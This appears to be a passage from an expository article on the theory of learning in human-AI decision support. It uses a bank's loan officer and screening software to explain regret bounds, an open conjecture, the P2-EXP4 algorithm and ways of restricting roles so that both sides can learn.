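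Bordt and von Luxburg consider such codes unrealistic between a person and a program, and contrary to the idea of opacity. In a bank, they would also mean deciding four people's loans without regard to their merits. But the definition of worst-case regret still allows them, because the two sides can agree on their learning methods before they see their policies. Theorem 3 excludes them by assuming that the reviewer can only take decisions that their one policy recommends.

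The first construction also needs the assumption because a reviewer who ignored the rule and approved everyone would earn 1 every time, leaving nothing to learn. Bordt and von Luxburg describe a harder version in which the link between policies and messages and the rewarded decision both change at random for every applicant. The reviewer can no longer tell which policy would have sent which message, and so cannot do the software's learning for it. They are convinced that the lower bound holds in this version even if the reviewer may decide freely, but they only sketch the argument.

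A different problem shows more clearly how much players can gain from a code. In Bubeck and Budzinski (2020), *Coordination without communication*, two players, Alice and Bob, repeatedly choose among three actions, as two radio devices might choose among channels. If they choose the same one, both suffer the maximum loss. Earlier methods used these collisions as signals. If Bob keeps losing on a channel that should sometimes work, he can infer that Alice is using it. Bubeck and Budzinski found a method that, with very high probability, avoids all collisions and still keeps regret over T rounds to the order of √(T log T).

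Suppose Alice and Bob plan to do one thing if channel 1 looks better than channel 2 by more than 0.05, and another if it doesn't. If the true difference is close to 0.05, Alice may measure 0.051 and Bob 0.049. They then follow different branches of the plan and may collide repeatedly. A different fixed cutoff only moves the problem to a different pair of channels. Bubeck and Budzinski let the players draw the cutoff at random from a source they both see, so that it is unlikely to fall near the true difference. They also arrange the plan so that players on neighbouring branches don't collide.

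*Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke, 2020) extended the result to any number of players and actions. Learners can therefore coordinate well without exchanging messages if they agree on a detailed plan first. The guarantee is of theoretical interest only, because the two-player bound has a constant of 2²⁰, or about a million, and becomes useful only after the players have made trillions of choices. Alice and Bob also estimate the same three numbers, whereas a bank's software and its officer have different information and options.

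*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a model closer to the bank's situation, in which a person has private information and a machine has to act on it. The person acts first, the machine sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. In screening the order is reversed, with the machine going first and the person deciding. If the two haven't agreed on a code beforehand, the paper's method keeps regret to about T^(3/4) over T rounds. If they have, the person can use a string of actions to tell the machine which policy to switch to, and regret falls to about √T. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring other factors, that is 100 instead of 1,000. Both figures measure regret against about 63 percent of the best pair's payoff, because aiming higher is computationally intractable under a standard assumption. The paper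 leaves open whether learners can reach the √T rate without a code, and what happens when the machine also has private information, as a bank's software does.

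## What is proved and what is conjectured for yes-or-no suggestions

If the reviewer never changes, the software learns quickly when its suggestions are yes or no, but may learn slowly when every machine policy sends its own message. Bordt and von Luxburg prove a guarantee for yes-or-no suggestions when the reviewer is also learning, such as when a bank's officers are still learning when to override software that suggests approving or refusing. They conjecture that no method can do much better.

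### What the guarantee is worth

Suppose both sides have the same number of policies, so N1 = N2, and the officer can tell the software which of its policies to use for each applicant. The two can then keep expected regret below

√(8T × N1 × ln N1).

For 10,000 applications and 100 policies on each side, this is a regret of about 6,070, or 0.607 per application, compared with a total of 429 for one learner whose partner is fixed. In the earlier example, a bank that refused every self-employed applicant lost only 0.18 per applicant, so a guarantee of 0.607 is of no practical use.

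The next table shows how many applications each guarantee needs to bring the average loss down to 0.05.

| Policies on each side | One learner, partner fixed | Two learners who share everything | Two learners with private information and opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,100 | 2,200 | 4,400 |
| 16 | 4,400 | 8,900 | 142,000 |
| 100 | 7,400 | 14,700 | 1.47 million |
| 10,000 | 14,700 | 29,500 | 295 million |

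The guarantee for two learners who can't see each other's information requires 2 × N1 times as many applications as the guarantee for one learner, or 200 times as many with 100 policies on each side. The 2 comes from looking for a pair of policies instead of a single one, and the N1 comes from the hidden information. A bank with 100 models would probably never collect enough data, though a bank with two would hardly notice the difference.

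These figures compare guarantees and don't measure what real banks have needed. A better method or proof might lower them, and the conjecture is about how much lower they could go.

### The conjecture

Conjecture 7 of Bordt and von Luxburg concerns yes-or-no suggestions, two possible decisions and N1 = N2. They conjecture that there is a constant c > 0, the same for all T and N1, such that worst-case regret satisfies

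R_T ≥ c√(T × N1 × ln N1).

If the conjecture is true, the guarantee already grows at the correct rate and only its constant can improve. Otherwise, some method may be able to learn from far fewer applications, perhaps a number that grows only with the logarithm of N1.

Known results give a much weaker lower bound. If the suggestions have nothing to do with the applicants, the reviewer is an ordinary single learner with two possible decisions, and worst-case regret is at least of order √(T ln N1). The proved upper and lower bounds therefore differ by a factor of √N1. For 100 policies, ignoring constants, that is a factor of 10 in regret, or 100 in the number of applications needed to reach a given average regret.

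### A problem with one good pair

Bordt and von Luxburg also describe a problem that they believe is the worst case. For each applicant, one decision pays 1 and the other pays 0, and a coin toss determines which. Every machine policy suggests approving or refusing at random, independently of the others. One machine policy and one override policy are special. Together they reach the correct decision with probability 0.5 + Δ, and every other pair reaches it with probability 0.5. With Δ = 0.1 and 100 policies on each side, the average payoffs are:

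| | The special override policy | Any of the 99 others |
|---|---|---|
| The special machine policy | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Any of the 99 others | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The special override policy responds correctly 60 percent of the time when it receives the special machine policy's suggestion and 40 percent of the time when it receives the opposite suggestion. Any other machine policy makes the same suggestion as the special one for half the applicants and the opposite suggestion for the rest, so with it the override policy responds correctly (60 + 40)/2 = 50 percent of the time.

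In the earlier example with a strict and a lenient model, the bank could get stuck with the second-best pair. Here, 9,999 of the 10,000 pairs perform equally badly, so no single pair is second best. If one side finds its special policy, it gains nothing until the other side finds its own too.

### Keeping the special override policy hidden

For a given applicant, an override policy gives one of four responses: follow the suggestion, reverse it, approve regardless or refuse regardless. The officer can count how often each of their policies gives each response without looking at any payoffs, so the problem would be too easy if the special policy stood out in this count.

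Bordt and von Luxburg give the other override policies the following probabilities, which they say match those of the special one:

- approve regardless: 0.25 − Δ²
- refuse regardless: 0.25 − Δ²
- follow the suggestion: 0.25 + Δ²
- reverse the suggestion: 0.25 + Δ²

The match is easy to check if the special policy draws its responses to the two possible suggestions independently. The policy ignores the suggestion when both responses are the same decision, which makes them both correct or both wrong. Each of these two cases has probability (0.5 + Δ)(0.5 − Δ) = 0.25 − Δ². Approving and refusing are equally likely to be correct, so "approve regardless" and "refuse regardless" also have probability 0.25 − Δ² each. The remaining 0.5 + 2Δ² is split equally between following and reversing the suggestion.

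With Δ = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.24 and 0.26. The small differences from 0.25 matter because, if the other 99 policies gave each response with probability 0.25, the officer could find the special policy just by counting how often each policy ignores the suggestion. Those 99 would ignore it for 50 percent of applicants, and the special policy would ignore it for 48 percent. As a rule of thumb, the number of applicants needed to detect a gap is one over the gap squared, so a gap of 0.02 takes about 2,500. Finding one such policy among 100 multiplies this by ln 100, for a total of about 11,500.

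The machine policies need no such adjustment, because they all suggest approving half of the time and give no other clue.

### A weak signal and a full loss

Suppose the software and the officer both begin by choosing policies at random. When the software uses its special policy, the officer uses their own special policy for one applicant in 100. The software's special policy therefore averages 0.5 + Δ/N1 = 0.501, and its other policies average 0.500. The officer faces the same small difference between override policies. Meanwhile, the bank loses almost the full 0.1 per application.

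Detecting a gap of 0.001 takes about a million applications, and the bank would lose about 100,000 while doing so. The gap widens once one side begins to favour its special policy, but at the start neither side has any reason to. This shows only that random choice is a bad way to begin, although Bordt and von Luxburg take it as a strong sign that regret doesn't grow only with the logarithm of N1. The two sides can do much better if one of them keeps its policy fixed for a while.

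### Knowing every outcome is not enough

The difficulty remains even when no outcomes are missing. One decision earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, so both sides know after every application which decision was correct. To get this feedback, a bank would have to learn whether each refused applicant would have repaid, and it could still have the coordination problem if it did. Some professions do get such feedback. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the example of doctors who start an antibiotic before the laboratory results arrive and later see whether the infection was resistant.

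The officer still lacks the suggestions that the software's other policies would have made. If the officer received all 100 suggestions for every applicant, they could score all 10,000 pairs at once. By the same rule of thumb, they would find the good pair after about ln(10,000)/0.1² ≈ 920 applications.

Shamir (2013), in *Fundamental Limits of Online and Distributed Algorithms for Statistical Learning and Estimation*, proves that a similar bottleneck slows a single learner. Suppose someone tosses d coins in each round. One lands heads with probability 0.5 + ρ, and the rest are fair. A learner who records every toss can find the biased coin in about ln d/ρ² rounds, but a learner who can keep only b bits of information from each round needs on the order of (d/b)/ρ² rounds, however they choose the bits. With 100 coins, a bias of 0.1 and one bit per round, the two formulas give 460 and 10,000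 rounds.

The constants in the proof are weak. For 100 coins, the theorem shows only that an even chance of finding the biased coin takes at least about five rounds, so it is useful mainly for its growth rate. It also doesn't apply directly to the bank, because Shamir's learner forgets everything except the bits it kept, while the software and the officer each remember all their own information and are limited only in what they tell each other.

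### A rough argument for the conjectured rate

The following argument is a heuristic. Suppose the software keeps to one policy while the officer tests all 100 override policies against it. If the software has picked its special policy, one override policy is correct 60 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. Finding it takes about

ln N/Δ² = ln 100/0.1² ≈ 460 applications,

where N is the number of policies on each side. If the software has picked one of the other 99, every override policy is correct about half of the time. The officer then knows that this machine policy was the wrong one, but knows nothing new about the rest. The software moves on to its next policy and the officer starts again. In the worst case, they have to go through all 100 machine policies, which takes about 46,000 applications.

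The figure of 460 is approximate. Shamir's bound for the learner who records everything guarantees 95 percent reliability after about 1,660 rounds. A lemma that Chase and colleagues use implies a lower bound for a related task. A test that can tell with 95 percent reliability whether any of the 100 policies is better than the rest must take at least 29 rounds on average when none is.

The search takes N ln N/Δ² applications and costs about Δ for each of them, so it costs N ln N/Δ in total. The loss also can't exceed ΔT, which is what the bank would lose by never finding the good pair. The two amounts are equal when Δ = √(N ln N/T), and the loss is then

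√(T × N × ln N),

which is the conjectured rate.

For 10,000 applications and 100 policies, this happens at Δ ≈ 0.21, and the loss is about 2,150. The guarantee is 6,070, so even if the conjecture is true, the guarantee may be too high by a factor of about three. With Δ = 0.1, the search would need more than the 10,000 applications available, but the bank could lose at most 1,000.

A refined version of this search also works as a learning method, without the officer having to tell the software which policy to use. The two sides follow a timetable agreed beforehand, as they do when testing the pairs one by one, but the software now keeps each of its policies for a block of applications while the officer learns the best response to it. They then drop the machine policies whose blocks went clearly worse and repeat with longer blocks. A rough calculation gives regret of order √(T × N × ln(NT)),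 only slightly above the conjectured rate. The message from the officer to the software is therefore convenient but not necessary for this rate.

### Why the argument is not a proof

The heuristic shows that one sensible way of searching takes about 46,000 applications. A proof would have to cover every other method, including ones nobody has thought of. With another method, the software might learn something about its other 99 policies from the officer's decisions while the officer is testing one.

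Conjecture 7, unlike Theorem 3, also allows the two sides to communicate in code. In the candidate problem, using a code does no more harm than ordinary exploration, since almost every pair averages 0.5 anyway. Suppose the software uses its suggestions to tell the officer what each of its 100 policies suggested for one past applicant. At one yes or no per application, this takes 100 applications. The officer needs about 920 such lists to find the good pair, so the total is about 92,000 applications, twice as many as the simple search needs. Bordt and von Luxburg believe that codes make no difference to the worst case, and this calculation is consistent with that, but a cleverer code might do better.

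For a single learner, Chase and colleagues used a search of this kind to prove a lower bound. They divide the experts into batches and hide one slightly better expert in one of them. The learner must examine the batches one at a time, and each takes on the order of ln n/Δ² rounds, where n is the number of experts in a batch and Δ is the better expert's advantage. For 100 batches of 100 experts and an advantage of 0.1, their proof implies that the learner needs at least about 1,150 rounds on average, while the heuristic gives 46,000.

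Their proof relies on two conditions that the screening problem doesn't meet. First, each batch has its own pair of actions, so trying one batch reveals nothing about the others, whereas all machine policies in screening share the same two suggestions. Second, their adversary gives a batch new advice only after the learner has tried that batch, which prevents the learner from gathering evidence about several batches at once. Loan applicants in the screening model don't react to the bank in this way.

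A more basic obstacle to borrowing the proof is that two learners who share everything can solve the candidate problem quickly, with regret below √(8T ln N1). Any proof of the conjecture must therefore use the fact that the software and the officer hold different information, and must bound how much they can tell each other through suggestions, decisions and payoffs. *Communication Complexity of Estimating Correlations* (2019) discusses a possible tool, an inequality for problems in which two parties with related data exchange messages in both directions. Nobody has yet shown that it is strong enough for screening, where both parties also see the result of every decision.

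### Still open in December 2026

Nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of Conjecture 7 as of early December 2026. That could change soon, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that an AI system has proved a conjecture he co-authored in 2009, and writes that long-standing open problems in theoretical computer science are now being solved in quick succession.

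The large collections of AI-produced results do not seem to cover this problem. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October, and none of their titles mentions the problem. One group deals with the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, which concerns how much a single yes-or-no summary of data can reveal about a noisy copy of that data. This is close to the question of how much a reviewer can learn from a suggestion, so some of the techniques may carry over.

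In *VALG*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried an AI system on nine questions from five open problems in learning theory. The system produced results that fully matched two of the questions. For the other seven, it produced special cases, conditional theorems or results for restricted methods. Conjecture 7 was not among the nine, but similar partial results would be useful for it too, such as a proof of the conjectured rate for reviewers who never signal in code.

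## Letting the reviewer choose among candidate models

Conjecture 7 may stay open for a while, but a bank whose software and officers are both learning has to decide now how they will search for a good pair of policies. Some ways of searching need far more applications than others.

### Trying every pair

The most expensive way is to test the pairs one by one, as described earlier. Bordt and von Luxburg use a method called MOSS to choose which pair comes next. The software and the officer number their policies from 0 and give the combination of machine policy a and override policy b the number a × N2 + b. With 100 override policies, pair 203 means machine policy 2 and override policy 3. Once they have tried every pair, both sides calculate an index for each one before every application and use the pair with the highest index:

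index = average payoff so far + √(ln(T/(N × s))/s)

Here N is the number of pairs, and s is the number of times the two sides have tried this pair. The second term is an uncertainty bonus that drops to zero once s reaches T/N.

Suppose T is 10,000 in the example of the bank with a strict and a lenient model. The strict model, paired with an officer who overrides only refusals, has averaged 0.80 over 400 applications, so its bonus is 0.07 and its index is 0.87. The lenient model, paired with the same kind of officer, has averaged 0.66 over 50 applications, so its bonus is 0.28 and its index is 0.94. MOSS therefore favours the pair with the lower average, because 50 results still leave a lot of doubt about it.

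The method is slow because each payoff counts for only one pair. With four pairs, the proved bound on average loss becomes informative, meaning it falls below 1, after 2,500 applications. With five models and 100 override policies, there are 500 pairs, and the bank must handle 312,500 applications to reach that point. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) also shows that ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable when the data come from MOSS or related algorithms, so the bank would need fresh data to report how good its chosen pair is.

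### The reviewer picks the model

P2-EXP4, which Bordt and von Luxburg propose as an improvement, uses one extra channel of communication: the reviewer tells the software which machine policy to run. (The reviewer is Player 2 in their model, hence the name.) In a bank, this could be a menu on the officer's screen. The officer's side keeps a table of weights with a row for each machine policy and a column for each override policy. The weights start out equal and add up to 1. For each applicant, the two sides do the following:

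1. The officer's side adds up the weights in each row. The total is the probability of using that machine policy. It draws one at random and tells the software to run it.
2. The software applies this policy to the file and sends the suggestion.
3. The officer's side works out what each override policy would do with the suggestion and the officer's own information. Using only the weights in the row that it drew, it then draws "approve" or "refuse" in proportion to the weight behind each.
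4. Both sides observe the payoff y. The officer's side estimates the payoff of the decision as 1 − (1 − y)/(q × p), where q is the probability of the machine policy and p is the probability of the decision once that policy was running. The other decision gets an estimate of 1.
5. Each pair in the drawn row receives the estimate for the decision it would have led to. Every pair in the other rows receives an estimate of 1.
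6. The officer's side multiplies each weight by e^(η × estimate), where η is the learning rate, and rescales the table so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the bank has only the strict and the lenient model, and the officer overrides either only refusals or only approvals. All four pairings of model and officer start at 0.25. A shopkeeper applies, the officer's side draws the lenient model (q = 0.5), and the model suggests approving. An officer who overrides only refusals would approve, but one who overrides only approvals would refuse, because the shopkeeper mentioned in the interview that his main customer has left. The draw is "approve" (p = 0.5), and the shopkeeper defaults.

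The payoff is 0, so the estimate for approving is 1 − 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = −3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight of the pair that made the loan becomes 0.25 × e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.185. The other three become 0.25 × e^(0.1) ≈ 0.276. After rescaling, the table is:

| | Officer overrides only refusals | Officer overrides only approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Lenient model | 0.18 | 0.27 |

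The officer has learned something about both ways of using the lenient model, but nothing specific about the strict one. Both strict pairs gained weight only because another pair lost it, and their weights are still equal. If the strict model would also have suggested approving the shopkeeper, using it with the first kind of officer would have led to the same bad loan, even though that pair gained weight.

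As with EXP4, no loan officer could do these calculations in their head. Bordt and von Luxburg reply that people with limited memory and attention generally cannot do better than someone who calculates perfectly, so the lower bounds still apply to real officers. They add that "the human" in the model doesn't have to be one person, since many judges or doctors use the same system and learn from one another.

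A bank could also have a computer keep the table, if its officers wrote their override policies as rules and recorded the facts that the rules use. This would work for a rule like "approve anyone with a letter that promises steady work", but not for judgements that officers can't put into words, which are one reason for having a reviewer.

### Why each extra model is expensive

Theorem 4 of Bordt and von Luxburg states that P2-EXP4 keeps expected regret below

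√(2TK × N1 × ln(N1 × N2)).

The proof treats P2-EXP4 as ordinary EXP4 in a problem with more actions. With two models, the actions are "strict, approve", "strict, refuse", "lenient, approve" and "lenient, refuse". Pairs with different models never recommend the same action in this enlarged problem, so they never share an estimate, as in step 5. There are K × N1 actions instead of K, and substituting this number into the EXP4 bound gives the theorem.

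The extra factor comes from noisier estimates. When the payoff is 0 and each decision is equally likely, a learner with one model estimates −1 for the decision it took. With two equally likely models the estimate is −3, and with five it is −9. The more extreme estimates occur less often, so the average over all draws is still correct, but the learner needs more applications to average out the noise. The number of override policies has no such effect, because one outcome provides an estimate for every override policy in the row.

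The next table gives the bound for 10,000 applications with yes-or-no decisions.

| Candidate models | 100 override policies | 10,000 override policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 429 | 607 |
| 2 | 651 | 890 |
| 5 | 1,115 | 1,471 |
| 10 | 1,662 | 2,146 |
| 100 | 6,070 | 7,434 |

With five models and 100 override policies, the guaranteed average loss is about 0.11 per application. Allowing 100 times as many override policies raises this bound by about a third, while doubling the number of models raises it by about half. A bank should therefore shortlist only a few models but can let its officers consider many ways of using them.

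With the same figures, lengthening the shortlist from five models to ten adds 547 to the bound, or about 0.055 per application. The guaranteed payoff improves only if the five new models allow a pair that is better by more than that amount. Over a million applications, the increase in the bound falls to about 0.0055 per application, so a large lender can reasonably try more models than a small one.

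The bank can reduce this loss further by running all five models on every file, showing the officer one suggestion, and storing the other four until after the decision. The officer's side can then work out what each of the 500 pairs would have done and update all of them with ordinary EXP4, whose bound is 499 instead of 1,115. This again requires written override rules, since without them nobody can tell how the officer would have responded to a different suggestion.

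In some families of models, one outcome can also be used to score several models. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested a system that gives people a list of possible labels for a picture and makes them choose from it. Its variants differ in list length. The researchers assumed that anyone who finds the right label in a long list would also have found it in a shorter list that contained it. Each answer then reveals how at least half of the variants still to be scored would have done, and regret grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of variants. For the 120 variants in the study, this reduces a factor in the regret from about 11 to about 2.

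No experiment can check the assumption directly, because it concerns what the same person would have done with a different list. But people were more accurate on average with shorter lists, except on easy pictures. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) uses a weaker pattern, that similar settings of a system produce similar average results. A lender can use a different pattern if its models differ only in their cutoff. For example, an applicant who scores 720 gets the same suggestion whether the cutoff is 650 or 700.

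### What a shortlist can leave out

The guarantee compares the bank only with the best pair on its shortlist. If the bank left out the model that would have worked best with its officers, the regret bound does not include the resulting loss.

Choosing the five most accurate models does not solve this. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) found that the most accurate model may not give the best team results when people either accept a recommendation or solve the task themselves. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) simulated team decisions and found that a combination of specialised models did better with people than a standard model, even though each specialised model was less accurate on its own. A shortlist should therefore include models that make different kinds of mistakes, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

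Bordt and von Luxburg reply that without further assumptions nobody can do much better than trial and error on a small number of models, so designers need a good idea beforehand of what makes a model helpful to people. They also point out that the usual practice of showing reviewers the score from a single prediction model is the extreme case, a shortlist of one. The reply is fair, but it doesn't identify which models a bank should pick. It also rests on Theorem 3, which doesn't cover yes-or-no suggestions, for which the claim is still unproven (Conjecture 7).

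A shortlist loses more when good models are rarer. If a bank picks five of 100 models at random, it has a 5 percent chance of including the best one, but a 68 percent chance of including at least one of the best 20. That is acceptable if all 20 are nearly as good as the best. In the problem that Bordt and von Luxburg believe is the worst case, only one machine policy is useful, and a random shortlist of five would miss it 95 percent of the time.

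### Trials with reviewers

Many developers already do roughly this when they train a few models on past data and then test which works best with the people who will use it. Bordt and von Luxburg consider this practice closely related to P2-EXP4, with the trained models as the machine's policies. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that has a simple linear model, a tree-based model and a deep learning model, and must learn from incoming cases which to use.

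Real trials need to switch models less often than P2-EXP4, which may switch with every applicant, because people adapt slowly to a new model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, had online workers play a game in which they could accept a program's advice or pay to work out the answer. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the program's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. If the better program made new kinds of errors, the workers earned less than they would have with the old one, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

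Such changes are common when a model is retrained. In the same study, a credit-risk model trained on 5,000 cases was better overall than one trained on 200, but it got wrong about a third of the cases that the smaller model had got right. People also don't always notice when a model gets worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites evidence that users often keep trusting a system after an update has reduced its performance. A bank should therefore tell its officers which model is running and let them use it for weeks before counting the results.

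The trial should also include officers who see no suggestion, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends for trials of hiring software. In the bandit model, this is a sixth machine policy, which sends every officer the same empty message. Adding it raises the bound modestly, from 1,115 to about 1,239, and lets the trial test whether the software helps at all.

Finding the best model for each officer separately loses much more payoff. Modiste, a tool described in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2023), learns separately for each person which form of help suits them. If 20 officers handle 500 applications each and learn nothing from one another, the bound is about 249 per officer, or nearly 5,000 in total, which is about half of the highest possible payoff. Choosing a model for each officer makes sense when each has thousands of cases or when the bank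 can group officers who work alike.

### Experimenting on applicants

In the worked round, a random draw decided whether the shopkeeper got his loan. Applicants who lose such a draw go without a loan, while the bank and later applicants benefit from the experiment.

Bordt and von Luxburg agree that exploring in this way is highly problematic when the stakes are high and usually requires the informed consent of the people affected. They defend the model as a description of the limits of learning, not as a procedure for live use. A developer may be able to explore only in a controlled study, such as one of how doctors respond to different recommendations, but this restriction makes learning harder, so the lower bounds still hold. This is a good defence of the theory, but it leaves open when, if ever, a lender may experiment on applicants.

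One solution is to experiment on cases that are already closed. The 2,751 people in Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's study had agreed to take part, and they classified pictures whose correct labels the researchers knew, so a poor variant of the system harmed nobody. A bank could likewise ask its officers to decide old applications using different models. But the bank knows the outcome only for loans it granted, and an old file may contain only a few notes on the interview.

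With live applicants, choosing the model at random is easier to justify than choosing the decision at random. The admissions study randomly chose between its two models, and the officers still made every decision. A bank that follows this example should shortlist only models it would be willing to use for every applicant. It would lose the guarantee of Theorem 4, because the theorem assumes that decisions follow the probabilities in the table.

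### Freezing one side, then the other

A bank can also let its two learners take turns. It freezes the software while the officer learns the best way to use it, then freezes the officer's policy while the software learns, and so on. With 100 policies to choose from, the one learner in each stage needs about 7,400 applications to reduce the average loss to 0.05.

If each stage finds the best response, the average payoff never falls, and the process must stop because the number of pairs is finite. *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (2022) studies this kind of procedure and notes that it stops at a Nash equilibrium, which need not be the best pair. A bank that starts with the lenient model reaches 0.85, because the officer learns to check approvals, while one that starts with the strict model stops at 0.80.

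A rough calculation shows how common such traps could be. Suppose the average payoffs of the 500 pairs were unrelated random numbers. A pair would be a stopping point if it beat the four other pairs with the same override policy and the 99 others with the same model. The probability of that is 1/104, so there would be about five stopping points on average, only one of which would be the best pair. With 100 models instead of five, there would be about 50. Similar policies usually perform similarly, so a real bank probably has fewer.

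Taking turns is safe under policy space independence, because the best model is the same for every override policy and one turn each is enough. It can also be safe when the two sides adjust numbers instead of choosing from a list. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) proves that, in one class of games with a shared benefit, alternating best responses reach the best outcome if that benefit is differentiable (roughly, has no kinks). Without this condition, the players in one of its examples stop at the choices 4 and −4, although 0 and 0 would be better for both. The bank is choosing from a shortlist of five separate models, so it can't rely on this guarantee.

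Companies often have people and models take turns without planning to, when they retrain a model on decisions that people made with the help of the previous one. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, show that this cycle can settle at any of several levels of quality. A company that doesn't know the right answers can't tell a good level from a bad one. The researchers asked people to pack the most valuable items into a knapsack with a weight limit, a puzzle that a computer can solve exactly. People who saw suggestions worth 72 percent of the maximum reached 89 percent, and people who saw suggestions worth 92 percent reached about 93 percent.

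Sühr and colleagues infer that with repeated retraining, performance in this task would settle at around 92 percent. People without any suggestions reached about 91 percent, so the gain would be very small. The inference is tentative because participants saw suggestions only from models trained on perfect solutions, never from a model retrained on earlier participants' answers.

A bank can avoid stopping at an inferior pair by starting once from each model on its shortlist. The officer learns the best way to use each model while it is held fixed, and the bank keeps the pair with the highest average payoff. The best pair always consists of some model and the officer's best response to it, so the bank can miss it only because of chance errors in the averages. With 100 override policies, this takes about 37,000 applications for five models and would take about 740,000 for 100 models.

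## Restricting the roles so that both sides can learn

Taking turns can leave a bank with an inferior pair of policies, and testing many pairs takes more applications than most banks receive. Both problems arise because the best model depends on how the officer uses it. A bank can remove or weaken this dependence by restricting what the software and the officer do, so that each can find its best policy while the other is still learning.

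### Policy space independence

Let V(f, g) be the average payoff per applicant when the software uses machine policy f and the officer uses override policy g. Policy space independence, as Bordt and von Luxburg define it, holds if for any two machine policies f1 and f2 and any two override policies g1 and g2,

V(f1, g1) − V(f2, g1) = V(f1, g2) − V(f2, g2).

The difference between two models must not depend on the override policy. With the strict and the lenient model it does, since it is 0.14 with one kind of officer and −0.20 with the other. If the other three payoffs stayed the same, the condition would hold only if the best pair averaged 0.51 instead of 0.85:

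| | Officer overrides only refusals | Officer overrides only approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Lenient model | 0.66 | 0.51 |

In this table the strict model is better by 0.14 with either officer, and overriding only refusals is better by 0.15 with either model, so each side's better choice is the same whatever the other does. But no pair can work especially well together, the way the lenient model and the officer who checks approvals did in the original example.

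Bordt and von Luxburg's Theorem 6 states that under this condition the two sides can each run EXP4 on their own and keep expected regret below

√(8T × max(K, |R|) × ln(max(N1, N2))),

where |R| is the number of different suggestions the software can make. For yes-or-no suggestions, 10,000 applications and 100 policies on each side, the bound is about 858, or 0.086 per decision. Getting the average loss down to 0.05 takes about 29,500 applications, compared with 1.47 million under the guarantee that doesn't assume the condition.

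Running EXP4 on both sides was not enough before, but the proof shows why it is now. Suppose the best pair is f* and g*, and the two sides are currently using f and g. Their loss splits into two parts:

V(f*, g*) − V(f, g) = [V(f*, g*) − V(f, g*)] + [V(f, g*) − V(f, g)].

The last bracket is the officer's loss from not using g* with the current model, and the officer's EXP4 keeps the total of these losses below √(2TK ln N2). The other bracket compares two models when the officer uses g*, which the real officer may not be doing. Policy space independence lets us replace g* with g in that bracket, which turns it into the software's loss with the current officer. The software's EXP4 keeps the total of these losses below √(2T|R| ln N1). In the example, both bounds are 429, and they add up to 858.

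If the software shows a score from 1 to 10, its part of the bound rises to 960 while the officer's stays at 429, for a total of 1,389. The theorem's formula gives 1,919 because it uses the larger of K and |R| for both parts. If the software writes free text, |R| has no practical limit, so the bound is useless.

Bordt and von Luxburg left open whether a weaker condition would also allow fast learning. Their proof still works with small violations. If the two sides of the equation never differ by more than δ, the replacement adds at most δ per application, and the bound becomes 858 + δT. With δ = 0.01, the bound is 958. In the original strict-and-lenient example, δ is 0.34 and the bound is about 4,260, or 0.43 per decision.

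A bank can partly check the condition by trying each of two models with each of two override policies. With 400 applications for each of the four combinations, the standard error of the difference between the two sides of the equation is at most 0.05. A violation of 0.34 would be obvious, but one of 0.05 would not, and the trial doesn't test the condition for the bank's other models.

### Dividing the cases by a fixed rule

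The simplest way to guarantee the condition is to divide the applicants by a fixed rule. The software decides some cases alone, and the officer decides the rest without using a suggestion. If p is the share of cases that go to the software, then

V(f, g) = p × (average payoff on the software's cases under f) + (1 − p) × (average payoff on the officer's cases under g).

Replacing f1 by f2 changes only the first term, which does not contain g, so the change is the same for every override policy, as the condition requires. The argument works whether the rule uses the file, the interview or a coin toss. Bordt and von Luxburg mention a procedure of this kind that Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2019 for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs.

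Each side also learns only from its own cases, which lowers the bound. If each side decides half of the 10,000 applications, each side's part of the bound is about 304 and the total is 607, the same as for two learners who share everything.

The bank gives up the chance to combine information about the same applicant. Suppose half the applicants have a strong file and half, independently, do well in the interview, and an applicant repays only if both are good. Among applicants with a strong file, only half repay, and the same is true of those who interview well. If a coin toss decides who handles each case, both the software and the officer should refuse everyone, and the bank earns 0.70 on average. If the rule instead sends strong files to the officer and weak ones to the software, the officer can approve those who interview well, and the bank earns 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.775. A good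 rule can therefore recover the benefit of combining the file and the interview, but somebody has to know the rule beforehand.

Learning the rule at the same time brings back the coordination problem. Suppose half the applicants are self-employed and half are salaried, and the officer averages 0.82 on each group. Model A averages 0.85 on salaried applicants and 0.70 on the self-employed. Model B averages 0.75 on salaried applicants and 0.80 on the self-employed.

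| | Officer takes the self-employed | Officer takes the salaried |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.835 | 0.760 |
| Model B | 0.785 | 0.810 |

Model A is better than model B by 0.05 under one rule and worse by 0.05 under the other. A bank that starts with model B and an officer who takes salaried applicants earns 0.81, and it would earn less if it changed only the model or only the rule. The bank would have to compare the rules one at a time, holding each fixed while the software and the officer learn. With 100 policies on each side, that takes up to 14,700 applications per rule, or up to about 74,000 for five rules.

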